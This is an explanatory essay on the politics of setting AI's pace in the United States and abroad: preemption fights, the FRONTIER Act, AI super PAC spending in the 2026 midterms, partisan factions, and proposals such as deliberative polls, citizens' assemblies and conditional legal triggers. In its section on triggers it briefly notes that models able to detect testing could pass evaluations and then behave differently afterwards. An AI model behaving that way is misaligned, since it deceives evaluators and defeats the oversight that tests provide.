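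The proposal to ban state AI rules returned in December, when House Republicans tried to attach it to the annual defense bill and failed after what Semafor called a fierce debate inside the party. Trump then signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the decision stayed with Congress and the courts.

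### What Congress did in 2026

Republicans still disagreed about how to treat technology companies after the White House published a framework for a federal AI law in March. When a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive, Senator Josh Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors, while Representative Kat Cammack didn't consider it a bombshell (Axios, *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*, 2026).

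Democrats also disagreed among themselves in June over a draft AI proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which Roll Call described in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A commission of House Democrats said the draft couldn't serve as a basis for productive dialogue. The Miami Herald reported that the labor federation AFL-CIO, the civil liberties group ACLU and an AI safety group all opposed its preemption of state laws. Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, replied that the commission spoke only for itself. He shared Trahan's sense of urgency but wanted real agreement first.

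Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These rules cover inspection and disclosure, not the pace of development. Another Obernolte bill, covered in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), would write the government's AI standards center into law.

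Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. That count evidently leaves out the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House had passed a day earlier. The act would require state utility regulators to consider charging data centers for some of the cost of new power generation. It had not become law by the election.

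In the Senate, Cruz chaired the committee responsible for most AI bills. IAPP reported that he would probably need the administration's approval before bringing up a large package by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

Trump had little interest in binding rules. Santaliz (2026), in *House votes to curb AI data center costs*, quoted his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." About two weeks later, the leaders of AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence, which Trump called "morally binding," according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest by Newsroom America.

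| Vote | For | Against | By party |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passes the budget bill with the moratorium, May 2025 | 215 | 214 | Only Republicans voted for it |
| Senate removes the moratorium, July 2025 | 99 | 1 | 52 of 53 Republicans and all 47 Democrats and allied independents voted for removal |
| House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act, September 2026 | 417 | 3 | Nearly everyone in both parties voted for it |

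Members of Congress find it easier to agree on bills that settle little. The last two votes were nearly unanimous, but in one, members voted only to delete a provision, and in the other, only to ask regulators to consider a rule.

### Six factions in two parties

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) sorts the people fighting over AI policy into six groups. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, a progressive nonprofit linked to Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology for Democrats.

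| Faction | What it wants | What it did in the 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Rapid progress, and one federal law that overrides the states | Funded candidates in both parties |
| AI Safety | Binding rules for frontier companies, with support from both parties | Funded candidates in both parties |
| AI Populists | Less industry control over AI | Attacked candidates, nearly all of them Republicans |
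| MAGA Populists | Limits on Big Tech and data centers | Had no campaign groups of their own |
| AI Ethics | Protection from present harms, such as discrimination | Spent nothing |
| Pragmatists | Workable legislation | Worked on the text of bills |

Gage's leaning shows a little in the names of the groups. The "Tech Right", for example, also funds Democratic campaigns through a group called Think Big, and its donors include the president of OpenAI. Still, the map explains some odd alliances. AI Populists and MAGA Populists both fight data centers, though they vote for different parties. AI Safety and AI Populists both want more regulation, but a waiting period for new models would satisfy only AI Safety, because AI Populists object mainly to who controls AI.

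Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI, from 1 for a skeptic to 5 for a booster. Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that the two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The scores rest partly on Newsweek's reading of public statements, and similar averages don't guarantee similar parties, since a party split evenly between 1s and 5s has the same average as one whose members all score 3. But the scores are consistent with the committee fights of 2026, in which members of the same party often argued with one another.

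### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the AI money in the midterms went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage puts their spending at $72.3 million, using federal filings collected by the publication Transformer up to November 6. Of that, $27.9 million came from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules.

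The main Tech Right network is Leading the Future. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. By Gage's count, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 the network sent $10 million each to an arm that backs Democrats and one that backs Republicans.

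Its rival, Public First, also has an arm for each party. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, lead the nonprofit at its center, which has received $40 million from Anthropic, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. The restriction may have less effect than it seems to, since a donation that covers policy work can free other money for campaigns. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million.

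Other trackers roughly confirm the total. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites the writer Molly White's count of $79 million across 68 seats.

The $27.9 million looks a few million dollars too low. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million by June, and Stan puts its general-election spending at about $10 million. Some spending may have been missing from the filings in early November. In the South Carolina Senate race, for example, Gage found $3.2 million in the federal records but $4.8 million in press reports.

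Nearly 30 percent of the total went to a single Democratic primary, for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so both sides could call the result a defeat. AI groups became cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found.

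Many of the advertisements appealed to party loyalty. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." The donors wanted allies in both parties, but such advertisements could deepen the general hostility between the parties that makes cooperation in Congress harder.

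### The midterm results

Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. According to Gage, they flipped more than 40 House seats. Leading the Future lost two competitive House races and also lost in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews beat a senator she called "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

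The results had been very different in the primaries. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed, 25 had won, one had lost and two were still awaiting their primaries, according to a CNBC report reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. These records mostly show that the groups were good at picking candidates who were already likely to win.

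Gage says two AI Populist groups won "11 for 11" against the candidates they targeted. Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so they defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans. If Democrats had a 90 percent chance of winning each of those nine races without any AI money, and the races were independent, there would be a 39 percent chance that all nine Republicans lost. In a wave, the results are correlated, which makes a sweep more likely. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so a Democratic wave can't easily explain his defeat, but one race is weak evidence.

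A better comparison uses the two networks that backed candidates in both parties. This table covers the general-election candidates Gage names, except those Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

Party predicted the results better than network backing did. Picking every Democrat to win and every Republican to lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates, compared with 8 for picking Public First's candidates to win and Leading the Future's to lose. In one Florida district where the networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, the industry network, beat the Republican backed by Public First, the safety network.

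Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI boosters. That proves little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts were also boosters. Ordinary party money makes the effect of the AI groups even harder to isolate. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, almost twice what all the AI groups spent. To estimate the effect of the AI money, researchers would have to compare races where the groups spent with similar races where they didn't, but the groups chose their races for reasons that also affect who wins.

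Voters were clearer about data centers themselves. On the same day, the industry lost 40 of 41 local measures in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Places where opponents are already organized are more likely to hold such votes, so the 41 measures are not a fair sample of the country. Someone can also want faster AI but oppose a data center nearby. If enough towns refuse data centers, they could slow AI even without a federal decision to do so.

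Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters depend on how the question was asked. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) described this as a majority calling data centers a top issue, which is a little stronger than the poll result. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reported that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI drove only 1 percent of votes, the lowest of any option. Both results can be right, because a voter can call many issues major but name only one as the most important.

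Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the same event that voters weren't angry about one particular thing AI had done, but felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control." This resembles the worry about AI's pace, though it comes from one adviser's conversations, not a survey.

### Why Congress hasn't decided

Party conflict blocks fewer laws than many people think. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee examined what congressional majorities had tried to pass since the 1980s and found that most major laws still passed with support from both parties. Majorities had not become more likely to pass partisan laws as the parties moved apart, and they usually had to compromise to pass anything important.

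AI legislation fits this pattern. The Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, passed the House by 409 votes to 2. Trump and many Republican leaders also wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, but preemption still failed, and more party discipline would have helped it.

Curry and Lee's finding offers limited reassurance, however, because they studied what becomes of a majority's priorities, and slowing AI has never been one. Also, if nearly every major law needs some votes from the other party, a leader can stop a bill by persuading colleagues to withhold theirs. Rep. Ted Lieu, for example, favored waiting until after the midterms, when Democrats would have more leverage, according to an article his office reposted. Lee had argued in an earlier book, *Insecure Majorities* (2016), that close competition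 for control of Congress gives parties such reasons not to cooperate. Party rivalry can therefore delay an AI bill even when the two sides want similar things.

Lobbying is a popular alternative explanation. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that neither party will exploit the public's distrust of AI because both fear the industry's money. Some of that fear is reasonable, given what Leading the Future spent against Bores, and when the threat of such spending deters a politician, it leaves no record. But the industry repeatedly failed to get preemption, its most consistent demand, and groups that want stronger rules outspent those that want lighter ones. The companies also disagree with one another. By summer, OpenAI had begun to support mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models and had distanced itself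 from Leading the Future, according to an article on the website of Encode, an AI policy group. Lobbying probably does more to weaken AI bills than to prevent Congress from making any decision.

Low priority explains more of the inaction on frontier AI bills. House Republican leaders had not committed to a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, but they held one about two months after it cleared committee, once data centers had become a campaign issue. They did not do the same for bills on frontier AI. Members of Congress have many other demands on their time, and few voters choose a candidate based on support for auditing AI developers.

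Fear of China, by contrast, unites the parties. On Newsweek's national security scale, where a high score means eagerness to compete, Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4, according to an earlier edition of *Media Monitor*. That fear could make leaders in both parties reluctant to slow American companies down. But it poorly explains why there is no law on audits or incident reports, which would take companies little time.

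Congress is also slow, and only a few percent of the bills its members introduce become law. The main calls to slow AI came between July and September 2026, late in the legislative year, so Congress's failure to act on them by December doesn't mean much. Slowness does less to explain why Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, since California's took only about a year.

The obstacle therefore depends on the decision. Divisions among Republicans were enough to stop preemption. Rules on audits and reporting have had sponsors in both parties, but not much urgency, and they are tied to the argument over state laws. In a Fortune commentary (2026), an advocacy group's policy manager complains that this argument is crowding out the federal framework. The biggest obstacle to a law that slows AI is Trump, who could veto it. He will face a Democratic Congress starting in January, so party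 conflict may matter more then.

In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) used an AI model to help make a rough count of members who have made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The count found 42 senators in the next Congress and 120 House members, though Amram checked the House figures less thoroughly. Even if all 42 senators supported a law to slow AI, it would be 18 votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need and 25 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Members who have expressed concern may also not vote for such a law.

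### Left and right in 33 parliaments

In other countries, arguments about AI divide left from right more sharply than votes on AI have divided the American parties. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify the speeches about AI and work and to code each speaker's fears, hopes and proposals. The model agreed with the lead human coder 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

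Only 5,317 speeches qualified, about one in 285. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 percent would enable AI through investment or support for adoption, 22 percent would regulate or restrict it, 21 percent would train workers, and 2 percent would compensate people who lose out. Chueri and Törnberg conclude that the main conflict is between enabling AI and regulating it.

| Party family | How its members mostly describe AI's effect on work | Main response |
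|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat | Regulate |
| Greens | Threat, less decisively | Evenly split |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enable |
| Liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives | Opportunity | Enable |
| Radical right | Opportunity | Enable |

Parties on the right are fairly united behind AI adoption, while parties on the left disagree with one another, and the largest of them, the social democrats, still lean toward enabling AI. Workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties, yet politicians in those parties talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do. Hawley and the American MAGA Populists look unusual by comparison.

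In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, whether people were on the left or right made no clear difference to how much they cared about AI safety. Politicians may therefore be more divided than the people they represent, although the survey covered policing and war as well as work. Politicians may also vote differently from how they speak, and "regulation" here covers much more than pace. Its largest part, 36 percent, concerned copyright, creative work and the media.

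Within the same party family, country and year, members of governing parties were also somewhat more likely to present AI as an opportunity, while members of opposition parties were somewhat more likely to call for regulation. Chueri and Törnberg can't tell whether power changes politicians' views, but governments have to answer for economic growth. Some Democrats in Congress may become less skeptical of AI if their party returns to power.

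## Ways to decide on the pace of AI in a divided country

Some campaigners for slower AI want to keep the issue out of party politics and win support from both parties, while others would rather have one party fight for their cause than have both ignore it.

### Both parties or one

The online essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* uses an analogy to argue that AI safety advocates should stay out of other political causes. An astronomer finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth, warns Congress, and posts about zoning reform between television appearances. Her views on zoning might be correct, but people would start to wonder how seriously she took the asteroid.

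The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since it involves regulating rich companies and signing treaties with rivals. It objects to campaigners who also air their views on housing, immigration or the Middle East, because each opinion gives somebody a reason to stop listening to them about AI. It argues that climate activists made this mistake and helped the fossil fuel industry present climate policy as part of a left-wing package. It recommends that safety organizations take no position on other issues, that their public figures keep quiet about other causes, and that the movement recruit champions in both parties.

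Some safety advocates now regret relying on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, because no Republican had endorsed it and so reporting safety tests came to look like a Democratic policy. Others think Republicans would have opposed it anyway, since they dislike regulation and wanted to undo whatever Biden had done.

The best argument for a partisan strategy is that politicians can easily ignore a bill that nobody fights over. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors in both parties, but the House had not voted on it by the election. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that a weaker side gains by widening a conflict, because bystanders join in. A party can also supply volunteers, money and eventually votes. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 with no Republican votes, and it survived when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House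 in 2017.

But partisan laws don't always last. Democrats alone also passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, in 2022, and Republicans cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits three years later. Repealing the health law would have taken insurance away from millions of people. Voters would lose nothing as visible if a later Congress repealed a waiting period for new AI models, so repeal would probably be easy.

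Readers of the essay also disagreed about which allies the movement should want. One argued that the left already distrusts AI companies, and that safety-minded people who avoided the left ended up working for those companies and helping them race. The author replied that many people on the left think AI is a scam and so reject the premise of worries about superintelligence.

Trump can veto federal bills until January 2029, and neither party can override him alone, which largely rules out a partisan strategy for passing a federal law he opposes. Waiting for a Democratic president could easily be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right. A partisan strategy is more practical in states such as California, where one party can pass laws alone.

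Conflict can still help a bipartisan bill, as the fight over data centers helped the Ratepayer Protection Act pass the House. But a law that slows AI would require much more of people than that bill, which requires little of anyone.

### Surprising validators

Researchers who study AI's dangers are split between "AI ethics," which deals mainly with present harms, and "AI safety." Bristow and colleagues think opinions are too varied to fit into two camps. They also worry that sorting into camps leaves fewer people who partly agree with both sides and help them understand each other.

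They suggest five ways to reduce the conflict. An organization can give each concern its own team, so that the two don't compete for priority. People from different disciplines can work on joint projects. Researchers can test disputed claims where possible, and companies can give the public a say in some decisions. Individuals can act as "surprising validators" by saying openly when they agree with the other side, which encourages others who privately agree but keep quiet because they think nobody else does.

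Bristow and colleagues propose these but don't test them. The best evidence that validators could work across parties comes from the vaccine experiment, in which people responded to corrections only from their own party's leaders. By that logic, Steve Bannon's signature on the superintelligence statement should do more to reassure a Trump supporter than another Nobel laureate's.

This method is fast and cheap, since one statement can reach millions of people in a day. It works only while the validator's own side trusts them. Marjorie Taylor Greene was an early Republican critic of the moratorium on state AI laws. In November 2025, Trump called her a traitor after disputes about other subjects, and she left Congress the following January. Her views on AI probably carry less weight with his loyal supporters now.

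### Conversations with chatbots

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Each participant chose a political issue, stated a view and discussed it briefly with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant, which would have been very hard to arrange with human partners.

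Chatbots that surprised participants reduced hostility the most. The table compares them with a chatbot that represented participants' own party and agreed with them. The second column is about how much warmer participants felt toward their own party than toward the other, and the third is about how much closer they thought they stood to their own party on the issue.

| Chatbot | Change in the warmth gap | Change in the perceived issue gap |
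|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points (11%) | −9.6 points (19%) |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points (7%) | −4.6 points (9%) |

Participants' own opinions didn't change. When their own party surprised them by disagreeing, the warmth gap shrank mainly because they felt colder toward their party, which isn't obviously an improvement. When 1,627 participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so people might not choose to have them.

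Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether arguing the other side's case makes people less hostile to their opponents. They assigned 469 Americans to argue with a chatbot, either for their own view or as devil's advocates against it, and another 58 to write an essay alone. Among those who used the chatbot, hostility fell slightly more in people who defended their own view than in devil's advocates, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Classroom studies had suggested the opposite. Devil's advocates did better when the chatbot discussed the issue cooperatively instead of debating to win, but paying a bonus didn't make them less hostile.

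Overall, the chatbot reduced hostility no more reliably than writing an essay did. The devil's advocates became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives during the two weeks after the first session, but Zhu and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and only ten people in the essay group were available for comparison.

Chatbots could hold such conversations with hundreds of millions of people at once, but a lack of trust may limit their effect. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, a strong warning of political bias cut the share of people who abandoned their misconception from 34.4 percent to 22.1 percent. The warned participants stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

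A conversation with a chatbot about the pace of AI would have an extra difficulty, because the company that makes the chatbot has a financial interest in the answer. Someone who hears arguments for a waiting period from Claude, or against one from Meta AI, would have good reason to be suspicious even if the chatbot were fair.

### Deliberative polling

In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey a random sample of voters, bring them together to study and discuss an issue, and survey them again. *America in One Room*, a large American example, gathered 526 registered voters in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without taking part.

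*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the deliberation worked. Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy on a scale from 0 to 10. They read arguments for and against each proposal, which experts with opposing views had checked for balance. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and put their questions to panels of experts. They didn't have to reach a joint decision, and they gave their final ratings confidentially, so they had less reason to go along with the group.

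The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each, most Democrats and most Republicans with a view took opposite sides, and at least 15 percent of each party chose the most extreme rating on their side. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reported that the parties' average ratings had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 by the end of the weekend. Opinion shifted by as much as 40 percentage points among Republicans on the harshest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed. Participants also became much less hostile to the other party. People "began to see one another as human beings," Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, told Stanford News (2021).

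In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, balanced information made people with different values disagree more. Kahan's participants read it alone, while those in Dallas discussed it with people who disagreed with them, which may explain the different results. In earlier Deliberative Polls, people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. The next table shows how far participants moved on the polarized proposals, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The figures are averages across all participants, so they show how well the changes lasted but not how far apart the parties were.

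| Issue | Change by the end of the weekend | Change remaining ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −1.17 | −0.34 |
| Foreign policy | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Economy | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| Health care | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Environment | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The weekend's effect on policy views seemed to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group over the same ten months. The weekend did have a lasting effect on political engagement, and a year later participants still differed from the control group in whether and how they voted.

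Fishkin and his coauthors argue that a Deliberative Poll is still a good way to consult the public even if participants' changes of opinion fade, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is fair if a government acts on the result soon. But if a legislature takes three years to act, it will answer to voters who never attended, and even the participants may have gone back to their old views.

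Deliberation could still be useful on AI, though for a different reason. The parties already agree that AI is moving too fast, but ordinary polls can't show what people would accept in return for slower progress, because the answers depend so much on a question's wording about China. Participants in a Deliberative Poll could hear evidence about the size of America's lead and the likely effect of a 60-day wait before answering.

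Recent public deliberations on AI have covered subjects other than its pace. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on software that makes predictions and decisions about people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents at a forum with partners including Meta and Microsoft, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if users had to approve actions first. The subject suited companies deciding how to design a product, but asking whether they should build the next model at all would have been a bigger test of their interest in public opinion.

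A few hundred people in discussion groups are enough to estimate what informed voters would think, but far too few to change public opinion nationwide. Involving one percent of America's roughly 170 million registered voters in groups of 13 would require about 130,000 groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that AI tools for summarizing discussions could let tens of thousands of people take part while keeping the groups small. That would still be less than 0.1 percent of registered voters.

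### Citizens' assemblies

Members of a citizens' assembly are also chosen by lot, but they usually meet over several months and agree on recommendations. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose an assembly for frontier AI that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

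The essay treats the AI race as a "stag hunt." A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. All of them would rather share the stag, so they leave only if they expect others to. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to a company, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. The company should slow down if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will too. With four rivals deciding independently, it would have to be about 93 percent sure that each one will slow down.

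Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries therefore need assurance more than coercion. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide some of that assurance. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators who work at a company's invitation and apply its own risk limits, so Landemore and Tang also call for a witness everyone finds credible.

The analogy works only if everyone would rather slow down together than win alone. A government that believes "whoever wins AI, wins" would rather win alone. It would keep racing even if it were certain that its rivals had slowed down, so an assembly's assurance would not change its decision.

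A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had also feared that there might not be enough time for the in-person assemblies around the world that Landemore would have preferred. The plan therefore has three stages. First, AI chatbots would ask people everywhere what they want from AI and what it should never do, and draft a statement of principles within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions. If time allowed, national assemblies and a global one would revise or replace it.

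AI companies have shown that they can consult people on a large scale. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. In 2022 Meta held online discussions with almost 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. But users of a product aren't a random sample of humanity, and AI summaries can distort what people say. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that found some models more secular or more individualist than any society in a survey of 88 countries.

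Companies also don't have to follow the advice. In 2023 Anthropic helped about 1,000 Americans write principles for an AI model and tested a model trained on them. But a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026.

Governments have a mixed record of acting on citizens' assemblies too. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year, about 19 months after the assembly first met. France asked 150 citizens for climate proposals in 2019. President Macron promised to pass them on "without filter" but rejected some, and in 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Ireland's assembly succeeded partly because a referendum gave the decision legal force. The United States Constitution doesn't provide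 for national referendums.

Nineteen months is quick for such a divisive question, but METR's time horizon would grow about 27-fold in that time if it kept doubling every four months. A global assembly might also deepen the party divide in the United States, where about six in ten Republicans want the country to regulate AI independently. An American assembly would avoid that problem, but the Chinese government would have less reason to trust it.

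### Agreeing in advance on a trigger

People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree now on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. Suppose a law would slow AI for 12 months, but only if independent testers found a specified sign before 2029. Someone who gives the sign a 20 percent chance would expect an average delay of 2.4 months, while someone who gives it a 50 percent chance would expect six. The skeptic expects only a short delay, and the worried person gets the full 12 months if the sign appears, which is when a slowdown matters most.

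Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave roughly these odds for an intelligence explosion before 2029, although a useful trigger would have to come well before the explosion. A conditional commitment doesn't help if people disagree about what to do once the danger is clear. For example, a legislator who thinks America must beat China at any risk would reject the law whatever test it used.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made promises of this kind. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. But each company sets its own levels and can revise them when they become inconvenient.

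Congress has written triggers into law, and they work better when they don't require another vote. Since 1970, extra weeks of unemployment benefits have started automatically when a state's unemployment rate meets criteria set by a formula. A 2003 law instead required the president to propose savings if forecasts showed Medicare, the health program for older Americans, relying too heavily on general taxes. Forecasts did show this, and President Bush sent Congress a proposal in 2008, but the House voted to suspend the procedure for considering it.

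An unemployment rate is also much easier to measure than a dangerous ability. If a law had been written to trigger when Anthropic's speed doubled, each side could have used the wide range around METR's estimate to argue that it was right. Models that can tell when they are being tested could pass and then behave differently afterwards, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would want a reassuring result.

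The choice of tester therefore matters as much as the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they will fund to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modeled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that a federal agency oversees FINRA, while no similar agency oversees the new body. A private agreement to slow down would also be legally risky. In September Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, although the accord the companies signed later that month allows them to meet and set safety standards.

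A citizens' assembly could help choose the trigger. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency to help set limits on what officials may do during it, and could judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. Assemblies are slow, but that would matter less if they met beforehand, because the members would finish before anyone needed their answer.

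A conditional law, which would slow AI only if the dangers people warn about materialized, would take as long to pass as any other, but Trump might find it easier to sign. He has said those dangers won't materialize. If he believes that and trusts whoever runs the test for them, he should expect the law to have no effect.
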